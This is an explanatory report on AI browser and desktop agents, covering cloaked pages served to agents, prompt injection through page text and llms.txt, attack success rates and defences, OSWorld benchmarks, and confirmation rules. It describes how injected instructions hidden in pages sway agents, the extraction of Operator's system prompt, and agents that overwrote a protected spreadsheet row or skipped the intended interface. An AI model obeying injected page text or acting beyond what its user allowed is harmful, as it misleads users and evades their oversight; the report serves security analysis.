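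The differences came partly from how each agent works. Skyvern, an open-source agent, filled in text fields without pressing any keys. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typed one character at a time and moved a pointer across the page. Their movements were different enough to tell them apart, even though their network connections looked almost identical.

That perfect score probably won't hold on ordinary websites. The researchers used one site and one set of instructions, and tested their program on the same versions of the agents that it had learned from. The program also used data from each complete session. After only three requests, the combined method scored just over 60 percent on a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications.

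Reliable identification helps a shop admit a customer's agent and block programs that copy its whole catalogue. A dishonest shop can also use it to recognize an agent whose user isn't looking at the page, and show that agent something different. Older forms of cloaking targeted search engines, and a person who clicked on the search result could notice that the page was different, but an agent's user may never open the page.

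Some website operators serve decoy text to suspected bots to protect their content from unwanted copying. If such a site misidentifies a customer's agent as a scraper, the decoy text can end up in the agent's answer and mislead the customer, even if the operator never intended to deceive customers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services fetch a page a second time as an ordinary browser and flag any text found only in the agent's copy. This could catch the publisher's sponsored text. It would be harder to use on pages behind a sign-in, where a second visit might interfere with the task. The agent's operator would also have to send a request without disclosing that it comes from an AI, which some websites would object to.

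### From a page fetcher to a cloud browser

The 21 percent refusal rate doesn't apply directly to an agent with a full browser. The software used to measure that rate requested pages without running their scripts, clicking anything or signing in, and it couldn't prove its identity.

Sites seem to refuse an imitation agent more because it cannot prove its identity than because it lacks a full browser. Of the 1,028 sites that the researchers could reach in every set-up, 19.3 percent still refused a full browser that called itself ChatGPT-User. When the researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher for 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation, the fetcher retrieved 77 percent. Sites blocked it from only 2 percent, and it skipped another 14 percent because of robots.txt or a similar request from the site.

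Of the sites tested, 17.7 percent refused the imitation Claude-User. If the real fetcher could open 77 percent of those, it would fail on about 4 percent of all sites. This is a rough estimate because the 77 percent is a share of pages, not sites, and comes from one company's fetcher.

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can also prove its identity, so public pages probably refuse it less often than they refused the imitation, though nobody has published its refusal rate. A site can also let an agent open the first page and block it later. Voorhees found that some sites refused to let the cloud browser sign in. The survey didn't test searches, forms or checkouts.

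An agent that works through an extension in the user's own browser should usually receive the same page as the user, because its requests carry the same browser name, network address and cookies. Its movements may still reveal that it is an agent. An agent that runs its own browser may reveal itself sooner. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all identified themselves as headless Chrome, and 18.6 percent of sites in the larger survey refused browsers that used that name.

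### How text on a page becomes an instruction

Nearly all the text aimed at AI systems is also on the pages people receive. Chen and colleagues searched pages sent in response to requests that carried an AI system's name, looking for phrases typical of instructions to AI. They found matches on 77 sites, 76 of which sent the same text to Chrome. Comparing the AI and Chrome versions of a page can't reveal such text when it appears in both.

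Text on a web page can affect an agent because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one long input. Labels can mark the source of each part, but the labels are also input. Training teaches the model to give the user's words more authority than a web page's, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so every time.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes it as a form of social engineering, like phishing emails. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering and less often simply tell the model to ignore its instructions. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will therefore miss some attacks, because a harmful instruction can look like ordinary advice from the website.

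Some websites try to influence AI systems openly. About 17 percent of the domains that Chen and colleagues could load publish llms.txt, a file meant for language models. About 70 sites use the file to tell models how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend.

The researchers tested 66 of these directives on six open models. The models' answers agreed with the directive 56.9 percent of the time when the models could read it and 50.0 percent when the researchers removed it. The researchers then told the models to treat website content as untrusted. Agreement fell both with and without the directive, but it was still 6.7 points higher with the directive.

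### Hidden text and text in pictures

Some parts of the DOM never appear on the screen, such as collapsed menus, image descriptions, and programmers' comments. Most of this material is harmless, but it can contain instructions. The agent receives it together with the visible text, and the user has no easy way to check it.

| Where the text is | Person | Agent that reads only the DOM | Agent that uses only screenshots |
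|---|---|---|---|
| In a visible review | Can read it | Can read it | Can read it |
| Farther down the page | Must scroll | Can often read it at once | Must scroll |
| In an element that the page hides | Doesn't see it | May read it | Doesn't see it |
| Inside a picture | Can read it | Usually gets only a description, if there is one | Can read it |

On Kang and colleagues' test site, one button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel. Of the six agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. The researchers class these two as reading mainly the accessibility tree or the DOM, and the other four as relying mainly on screenshots.

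An agent that reads only screenshots won't see instructions hidden in a page's code, but visible text can still mislead it. A person looking for the cancellation policy may skip the advertisements and the 40th guest review, while an agent may process every word in view. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents using both screenshots and page code can be attacked through either. Many commercial agents use both.

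The available figures don't show whether the text browser or the visual browser is safer. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent ignored 99.5 percent of irrelevant or malicious instructions in its text browser and 95 percent of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser. In the visual browser, it resisted only 67 percent of attacks that tried to make it fetch and reveal private data. But the text examples were synthetic and the visual ones came from people trying to break the system, so the visual test was probably harder.

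### Attack success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results for three kinds of work. The figures below are for models using extended thinking. An attacker "breaks" a scenario by succeeding at least once.

| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
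| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, desktop | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, desktop | 200 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |

The attacks succeed unevenly across scenarios, so an average rate is a poor guide to the risk in a particular task. On the desktop, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in a single scenario where roughly 1 attempt in 13 worked. The 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios all failed.

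No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is a strong result, although a sample that size can't rule out success in about 2 percent of similar scenarios. The test used attacks that Anthropic had collected, and a new kind of attack might do better. The Decoder contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

Resistance to attack has improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat reports that in February's desktop tests, attackers broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6 percent of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, like July's, in which Opus 5 failed in one.

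OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in its automated tests, compared with 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the earlier model's figures describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach. The same applies to Astra's figures.

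Both companies also used attacks from public competitions run by the security firm Gray Swan, covering coding, tool use and computer use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases and against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later round. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.0 percent of cases in Anthropic's results and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's.

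The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In Anthropic's results, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would work 38 percent of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0 percent. Attempts aren't independent because they almost never work in some scenarios and work repeatedly in others.

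Anthropic's desktop and coding tests were harsher than most real attacks in one respect, because the attacker could practice on the same scenarios. Someone who plants text on a public website usually doesn't know which agent will read it or what the user has asked it to do. But the same text can reach many agents, and if 100,000 read it and 0.2 percent obey, the attacker succeeds 200 times.

### What the defences achieve

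Better training has produced the clearest gains. With no other safeguards in place, the success rate of browser attacks fell from 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 to 3.70 percent against Opus 5. But a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. In the same test, the rate was 29.7 percent against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent against the smaller Sonnet 5.

Anthropic also uses probes, which inspect incoming content for signs of an injected instruction before the model acts on it. With Opus 5, the probes lowered the attack success rate from 0.56 to 0.18 percent in coding and from 0.54 to 0.25 percent on the desktop, though the one vulnerable desktop scenario remained vulnerable. With Opus 4.8, they lowered the desktop rate proportionally less, from 7.14 to 5.11 percent.

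Another safeguard checks the agent's outgoing actions and blocks those that look dangerous, whatever prompted them. Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines this check with the probes, reduced successful browser attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7 percent to zero, and on Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 percent. The results don't show how much each part contributed. But at least against the attacks in this test, a product built on a model that often falls for injections rarely carried them out.

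Some defences limit the damage an injection can do. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it turned off the agent's memory so that an attacker couldn't extract anything stored there, and restricted what the agent's terminal could download. An agent that is signed in only to a hotel site can't forward the user's email, even if an injection succeeds, but it also can't add the booking to the user's calendar.

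Willison argues that blocking 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will look for whatever gets through. He therefore welcomes OpenAI's plan to detect new attacks quickly and block them for all its users. This shortens the time an attack remains useful, but does not protect the first people affected.

All these defences look for instructions or harmful actions, but a page can mislead an agent without either. If a booking site shows agents free cancellation for a room that doesn't have it, the agent may do what its user asked and still book the wrong room. A second visit to the site under the same name would probably return the same false page, but checking the terms against the confirmation email might reveal the problem while there is still time to complain.

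## How much work can agents finish through a screen?

The best agents now finish almost nine in ten short desktop tasks. On a set of longer tasks, where the typical task takes a skilled person more than an hour and a half, they finish fewer than half in the best published runs. Both figures come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents.

### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

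The best-known benchmark of short tasks is OSWorld, which appeared in April 2024. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks in real web and desktop programs, some of which involve several programs at once. Each task has three stages:

1. A script prepares the computer, for example by opening a particular document.
2. The agent receives an instruction and works with the mouse and keyboard until it stops or runs out of steps.
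3. Another script inspects the computer and decides whether the task succeeded.

The last script checks only the result, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page. In the calendar example, it might read the calendar's stored data and look for a budget review on Thursday at 4 pm. An agent could pass by dragging the event or typing the new time. An agent that changed the time but never clicked Save would fail, even if it told the user the meeting had moved.

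Checking scripts can be wrong too, and tasks that depend on live websites can break when the sites change. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark at the University of Hong Kong, published a repaired version in July 2025 and described it in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the repair corrected tasks, made the checks more robust, and updated programs and websites. The site also lists the original results, in which people completed 72.36 percent of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24 percent.

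Agents have since passed the human figure. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated August 7, 2026, lists scores for general and specialized models limited to 100 steps. The model behind OpenAI's Operator scored 30.5 percent in July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9 percent in October, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1 percent in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0 percent in August. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also act by writing code, has the highest score, 90.2 percent.

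The comparison with people is rough because the human participants worked on the tasks before the repair. Most of the agents' scores also come from a single run. The scores depend on the step limit too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 42.9 percent of the tasks when it had 15 steps. Still, when an agent already scores 86 percent, a better one has little room to show its advantage. The tasks are also small, with the typical one taking a person about two minutes.

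### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a much harder successor to *OSWorld* with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks involve office programs, video editors, engineering software and 31 imitation websites, including a bank, an email service and a team chat.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in the email account, match them to bank charges and get the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence conflicts, the agent can ask a simulated user, an AI model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

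Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints, such as the correct amount in a particular field. Scripts check most of them. An AI model judges the rest, such as whether an edited picture looks right, and its judgments make up 11.5 percent of the total score. The tasks draw less directly on professional experience than they may seem to, because a small group of trained annotators produced about 90 percent of them after learning each professional field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software.

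### Partial score and completion rate

OSWorld 2.0 has two main measures. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent meets, weighted by their value. The completion rate is the share of tasks in which it meets every checkpoint. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper about agents that learn by exploring unfamiliar software, writes them as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Completion} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

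Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $s_i$ is the score on task $i$, from 0 to 1. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ equals 1 if the score is perfect and 0 otherwise.

The difference can be large. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists a run in which Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 68.3 percent but completed only 31.4 percent of the tasks. Snorkel is a data company that helped develop the benchmark. The tasks that Opus 5 failed to complete must have averaged

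$$\frac{68.3 - 31.4}{100 - 31.4} \approx 54\%$$

By the benchmark's count, the agent typically did about half of the work in those tasks. That could save a user some time if the missing half is obvious, but the user could lose time if they have to check 27 details to find the wrong one. An expense claim with one wrong amount might earn over 90 percent of the points, but the accounts department could still return it.

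A reader also can't work out an agent's completion rate from its partial score, or the reverse. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly the same partial score (49.5 and 49.3 percent), but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 18.5 percent. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9 to 41.5 percent, while its completion rate fell from 9.3 to 8.3 percent. Leaderboards also use different measures. Epoch AI charts the completion rate, while Steel.dev, which collects results from many sources, ranks by partial score.

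The same model at the same setting can get very different results. As of October 2026, Snorkel's table has a second entry for Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a partial score of 77.7 percent and a completion rate of 44.3 percent. The page doesn't explain the difference. Neither completion rate equals a whole number of tasks out of 108, but they match 33 out of 105 and 43 out of 97, so the runs may have left out some tasks. If the missing tasks counted as failures, the rates would be 30.6 and 39.8 percent, still a considerable gap.

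### Newer models

The table shows some of the results available by late November 2026. Most of the figures for the newest models come from Steel.dev's collection.

| Model | Partial score | Completion rate | Conditions | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline subset | OpenAI |
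| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | Not listed | Offline subset | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline subset, best of three runs | Google |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Maximum effort, lower of two entries | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release of the tasks | Yuan and colleagues |

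The order of the top six means little because the conditions differ so much. The offline subset contains the 82 tasks that work without an internet connection. It may be slightly easier than the full set for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent on the subset in OpenAI's test and 62.7 percent on the full set in Snorkel's run. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on both. OpenAI lists it at 70.2 percent on the subset, and Anthropic reports 70.6 percent on the full set from its own test.

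Steel.dev had no entry for the two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that computer use has improved, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions better vision and reasoning. Either could outperform everything in the table.

Models from the first half of 2026 did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

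### Time and cost

GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took an estimated 40 minutes or so per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times come from simulations of how quickly the models would respond, and they include tasks that the agent got wrong. People need a median of about 96 minutes per task across the full set, so Astra is probably faster than a skilled person on many of the tasks, but a user would still have to find and fix its mistakes. On Mind2Web, a separate set of web tasks, OpenAI says that Astra and an improved harness together finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous setup with GPT-5.6 Sol.

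Many agents save time by batching, in which the model returns several actions at once and the harness carries them out before the model looks at the screen again. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions per task but looked at the screen only about 103 times. Its completion rate was slightly higher with batching (20.6 percent) than without it (18.5 percent), even though looking less often could make it miss more changes.

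Some agents also need a high step limit to score well. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.7 with a partial score of 20.3 percent at 150 steps, 39.8 percent at 300 and 49.1 percent at 500. GPT-5.5, which batches its actions, reached 46.7 percent at 150 steps and gained little from higher limits.

A low price per attempt can be misleading if most attempts fail. Dividing the price by the completion rate gives the cost of each completed task:

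| Agent | Cost per attempt | Completion rate | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | about $351 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | about $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | about $185 |
| Simular Sai | $15.70 | 28.25% | about $56 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | about $52 |

Simular, which makes the Sai agent and helped develop the benchmark, reported Sai's figures itself. MiniMax M3 looks cheap here because it finishes 5 percent of the tasks at very little cost. Paying for more attempts wouldn't necessarily get the rest done.

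For comparison, 1.6 hours of work at $50 an hour costs $80. But the tasks an agent completes are often the shorter ones, which would have cost less than $80 to do by hand. The calculation also leaves out the time someone spends checking which results are correct.

More reasoning helped the earlier models less than one might hope. Opus 4.8 produced about six times as much output as GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only 5 points higher and its completion rate only 8 points higher.

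### OS-Omni

Most of the evidence so far comes from a single family of Linux desktops. OS-Omni, a benchmark from November 2026, tests whether agents can do similar work on other platforms. Its first release has 300 tasks, with 48 on each of its six platforms and 12 that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. In 180 of the tasks, the agent uses imitation apps built for the benchmark, such as a shop, a bank and a taxi service.

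People needed an average of 68 actions and 201 seconds per task. That is more than the 15 actions and 112 seconds of the original OSWorld, but far less than the 1.6 hours of OSWorld 2.0. Shen and colleagues also made their agents use the visible interface. The instructions for the desktop tests banned hidden scripts and other shortcuts, including automated use of the clipboard.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
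|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| All 300 tasks | 76.5% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 59.7% |

Shen and colleagues call Claude Opus 5.5 the strongest agent because it averages 68.5 percent when the seven task groups are weighted equally, compared with 66.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra completed more tasks in total, 201 to 200. Opus 5.5 has the higher average because it completed three more of the 12 combined tasks, a small group that counts as much as each of the others.

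All three models did better than people on Linux, and at least one did so on Android and on the web. On macOS and iOS, even the best model was more than 25 points behind people. Unfamiliar phone controls, such as the rotating wheels for choosing a date, might explain some of the gap on iOS, but not the one on macOS, which has ordinary windows and menus. Developers may have trained their models more on Linux because it is free to run on thousands of virtual machines, while the macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

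Smaller models did very badly. Qwen 3.8 27B completed 4 of the 300 tasks, although a model of the same name did far better in the Russian-language web tests described earlier. Success on short web tasks is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can handle longer ones across several systems.

### Perception, memory and checking

Some failures in OS-Omni begin with perception. The agent clicks the button next to the right one, picks the wrong cell in a spreadsheet, or misreads a label in a crowded diagram. Others are failures of memory or planning, such as when the agent forgets a value it copied from another program or repeats a step it has already finished. In the mock bank, one agent sent the same transfer twice. In the travel app, a second agent made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another.

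Shen and colleagues put failures to save, send or export the work in a separate group. In these cases, the screen looks right but the file or record is wrong. They also describe timing problems, such as typing before a program has finished loading. Their error analysis doesn't give the share of failures in each group, so it doesn't show whether perception or memory causes more of them.

The harness may have caused some of the memory failures. By default, each agent received only the current screenshot and its three most recent steps, a short history for tasks of this length. Written notes helped in Li and Shi's tests and might prevent some of these errors.

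Yuan and colleagues conclude more firmly that failures on OSWorld 2.0 mostly don't come from an inability to click or write code. They studied runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to see which difficulties each agent reached but failed to overcome. All three were weak at recovering information that the instruction didn't provide, keeping track of many items, resolving contradictions and noticing changes. In the terms of the first section, they had trouble estimating the hidden state from a long series of observations.

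In one purchasing task, a chat message overrode an order-approval rule while the agent was working, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed one person's approval. Both had access to the information, and neither failed because of a misplaced click.

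The agents also did little to catch their own mistakes. Recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7 percent of their activity, according to the paper. The agents left most tasks unfinished or partly wrong, so a lack of errors doesn't explain the low figure.

Perception still matters in some tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for the agents and 44 percent were hard. Yuan and colleagues trace much of this mismatch to tasks that require quick reactions or a careful look at the result, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen or checking an edited video. The original OSWorld study, by comparison, listed inaccurate clicking among the largest causes of failure. Better clicking seems to have removed many of those errors and exposed the problems with memory and checking that longer tasks bring.

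### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

In September 2026, Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, published a post titled "Computer Using AI is Solved." Two months earlier, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) had argued the opposite. Steelman Labs has a commercial reason to find fault with existing agents, because it is developing a rival kind with a separate component for fast pointer control.

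In September, just after GPT-6 Astra came out, Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI was presenting the model as the start of an era in which people use a mouse or keyboard only if they want to. Agents had already passed the human score on short desktop tasks, and Astra could find even tiny controls in professional software more than 90 percent of the time.

"Solved" is hard to defend for longer tasks. Astra's 72.6 percent is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, and the highest completion rates in the published runs of OSWorld 2.0 are between 40 and 45 percent. OS-Omni, which appeared after Furze's post, found that the same model completed half of the macOS tasks and a third of the iOS tasks. OpenAI doesn't seem to regard the work as finished either. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026), it describes more capable and efficient use of specialized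 software as its next goal.

Steelman Labs' main figures are also out of date. Its post gives 20.6 percent as the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, but Snorkel's lower entry for Claude Opus 5 is 31.4 percent. The post gives 26.2 percent as the best result on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult professional tasks. Snorkel now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2 percent on that benchmark. OpenAI reports 59.3 percent for Astra, possibly because it counts partial credit, though it doesn't say so.

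Agents' Last Exam is weak evidence of how much work agents can finish through a screen. Only 34 percent of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, and agents can do much of the rest with commands, code and direct connections to services.

Steelman Labs also argues that agents mostly avoid the interface. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to book a hotel suite through a website. Instead, it read the site's code, found the address where the site sends reservations, and submitted one there directly. Steelman Labs says that agents bypassed the intended method in most tasks, but Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in only about a third. GPT-5.5 devoted 78 percent of its activity to code, files and direct connections, while Opus 4.7 split its activity about equally between those methods and the screen.

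A shortcut like this often saves the user time and isn't always a fault, but it means a benchmark score reflects skill with code as well as skill with the screen. The same agent may do worse in a program that allows no shortcuts. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) goes further and gives its agent a direct way to run commands inside the test computer, so its results measure both skills together.

OS-Omni weakens the claim that agents take shortcuts because they can't operate an interface. Three general models completed more Linux tasks than people did, even though they weren't allowed to use scripts or command windows. They used the ordinary cycle of screenshots and actions that Steelman Labs calls a dead end. Opus 5 also scored higher than Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 because it is a better general model, not because it uses a new method of control.

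Steelman Labs' criticism of slow reactions has held up better. It cites WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that test reaction time and pointer control, on which people succeed more than 95 percent of the time and models succeed far less often. High scores on OS-Omni don't show that agents can react quickly, because most of its tasks pause until the agent acts. On the changing web pages described earlier, slow reasoning was still a common cause of failure in November.

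## When does an agent have to stop and ask its user?

An agent that gets only half of a task right may already have sent an email or placed an order before anyone looks at the result. Developers limit the damage by deciding in advance where the agent has to stop. They use four kinds of rule, and people tend to call all of them "permission":

- An access permission lets the agent open a particular website or program.
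- A confirmation is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve one specific action.
- Required supervision means that the agent works only while its user is present.
- A user-only action is a step that the agent has to leave to the user.

### One purchase, four kinds of permission

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT Work to buy running shoes in size 42 for no more than $120. With the cloud browser's default setting, ChatGPT asks for access permission before it opens the shop's website for the first time. Once the user has agreed and signed in, the agent can search the shop and put a pair in the cart. It doesn't need to ask before adding the shoes, because the user can empty the cart without paying anything.

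At checkout, the total comes to $118.40 with shipping. Paying creates a financial commitment, so ChatGPT should ask the user to confirm in the chat before it places the order.

The user's bank may ask for proof that the cardholder approved the payment, such as a tap in the bank's app. An agent in a cloud browser can't tap anything on the user's phone, so only the user can do this. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on November 23, 2026, lists bank card verification among the steps that xAI's agent, Grok Bot, hands back to its user.

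An agent on a shoe shop's website wouldn't normally have to be supervised. But the shop might email the user a code, and the agent might open the user's inbox to read it. In 2025, opening the inbox would have switched OpenAI's agents to "watch mode," in which they paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

### Operator's rules

When OpenAI wrote the rules for Operator, it ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. In one of its examples, the agent could buy shoes, but only with a safeguard before the purchase, because the wrong pair would frustrate the user. OpenAI did not allow the agent to buy or sell stocks.

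*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes part of OpenAI's instructions to the model, which Johann Rehberger extracted. The instructions required the agent to ask for a final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, such as submitting a purchase, editing data, sending a message or moving files. They also told it not to ask before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps.

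When an agent is buying something, it has the most information at the last step. If it asks its user then, it can give the final price and the delivery date, and one question covers the whole purchase. But some tasks have no clear last step. Many web forms save each change immediately, so an agent may have already edited the data before it reaches a button that looks final.

OpenAI used watch mode on sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, where the agent might share private information. It kept the mode for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, requiring the user to supervise the rest of a task once the agent had signed in to an email or bank account in its visual browser. Watch mode could detect when a user became inactive, but not whether an active user was reading the screen.

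Operator was instructed to refuse banking and other high-stakes tasks, but this safeguard depends on the model following the instruction. In a synthetic test, it refused in 94 percent of cases. In July 2025, OpenAI reported refusal rates for high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. A later version of Operator, based on the model o3, refused 98 percent of the time, while the newer ChatGPT agent refused only 89 percent of the time.

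### The confirmation tests of 2025

OpenAI also measured how often its agents asked for confirmation when they should have. The measure is called recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{required confirmations the agent asked for}}{\text{all required confirmations}}$$

The original test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI (2025) repeated it in May for the o3 version of Operator. The ChatGPT agent card, published in July, gives somewhat different figures for that version and the one tested originally.

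| Agent | Recall in the original test | Recall listed in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | Not tested | 91.0% |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the July figures for Operator are lower, though it may have changed the tasks or the grading. It calls the 91.0 percent an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test.

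The agents did better on the most serious actions. ChatGPT agent asked before 100 percent of financial transactions and changes to access permissions (such as who can open a shared document), and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. The o3 version of Operator also asked before every financial transaction in its test. But if the 20 categories were about equal in size, each had only about 30 tasks, and a perfect score on 30 tasks can't rule out a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

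OpenAI has since withdrawn both agents, so these results are history. Its help page for the cloud browser gives no comparable figure.

Recall doesn't count needless requests, so an agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100 percent but would be too tedious to use. OpenAI's confirmation results don't show how often its agents interrupted people needlessly.

OpenAI also reported that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent, but did not explain how it calculated this. If the agent asked 92 percent of the time, a 90 percent reduction would require users to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes it asked them about, which seems optimistic. OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the agent asked.

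### How missed requests add up

Even a very high recall leaves some actions unconfirmed. If an agent takes $N$ consequential actions and its recall is $r$, the average number it takes without asking is

$$N(1 - r)$$

An agent with 99 percent recall asks its user before 99 percent of consequential actions, so on average it takes 2 in every 200 without confirmation. With 91 percent recall, the average would be 18. A user who delegates ten such actions a day would reach 200 in 20 days. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in that time is about 87 percent, even with 99 percent recall.

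Failing to ask the user does harm only if the action is also wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the actions are wrong, or 10 in 200. If the agent has a recall of 99 percent and is no more likely to skip asking when it is making a mistake, an average of 0.1 mistakes would go through without a question.

The agent would ask about the other 9.9 mistakes. If the user notices four out of five of those, about 2 will go through with the user's approval. At that level of recall, how well users review what they approve matters much more than the agent's failures to ask.

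But the same misunderstanding may cause both problems. An agent that doesn't realize what a button does may press it wrongly and also see no reason to ask, like the agent in Wang and colleagues' example that treats "Confirm Delete" like "Next". In the worst case, both missed requests would fall among the ten mistakes, and 20 times as many errors would go through without a question.

### The rules in late 2026

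Current products differ in what they ask about and how long an answer lasts:

| Product and date | Access | Confirmation | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, about October 2026 | By default, asks before each new site | Before actions that are hard to reverse or create a real-world commitment | Some final steps, depending on the site |
| Dots, December 2026 | The same site settings, plus approval to use a saved login | Before a payment or booking | The most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money |
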